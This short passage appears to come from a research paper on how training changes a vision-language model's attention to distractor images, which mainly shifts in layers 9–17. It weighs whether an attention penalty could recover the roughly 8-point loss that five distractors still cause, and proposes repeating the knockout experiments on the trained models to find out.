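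It is unclear how much a penalty on attention to distractors would add. After training, the question's tokens attended less to the distractors and more to the relevant image, mainly in layers 9–17. This happened both with augmentation alone and with answer matching, although neither loss includes an attention term. Five distractors still lowered each model's score by nearly 8 points. Repeating the knockouts on the trained models would show how much of that drop still depends on attention to the distractors, and so how much a penalty could recover.
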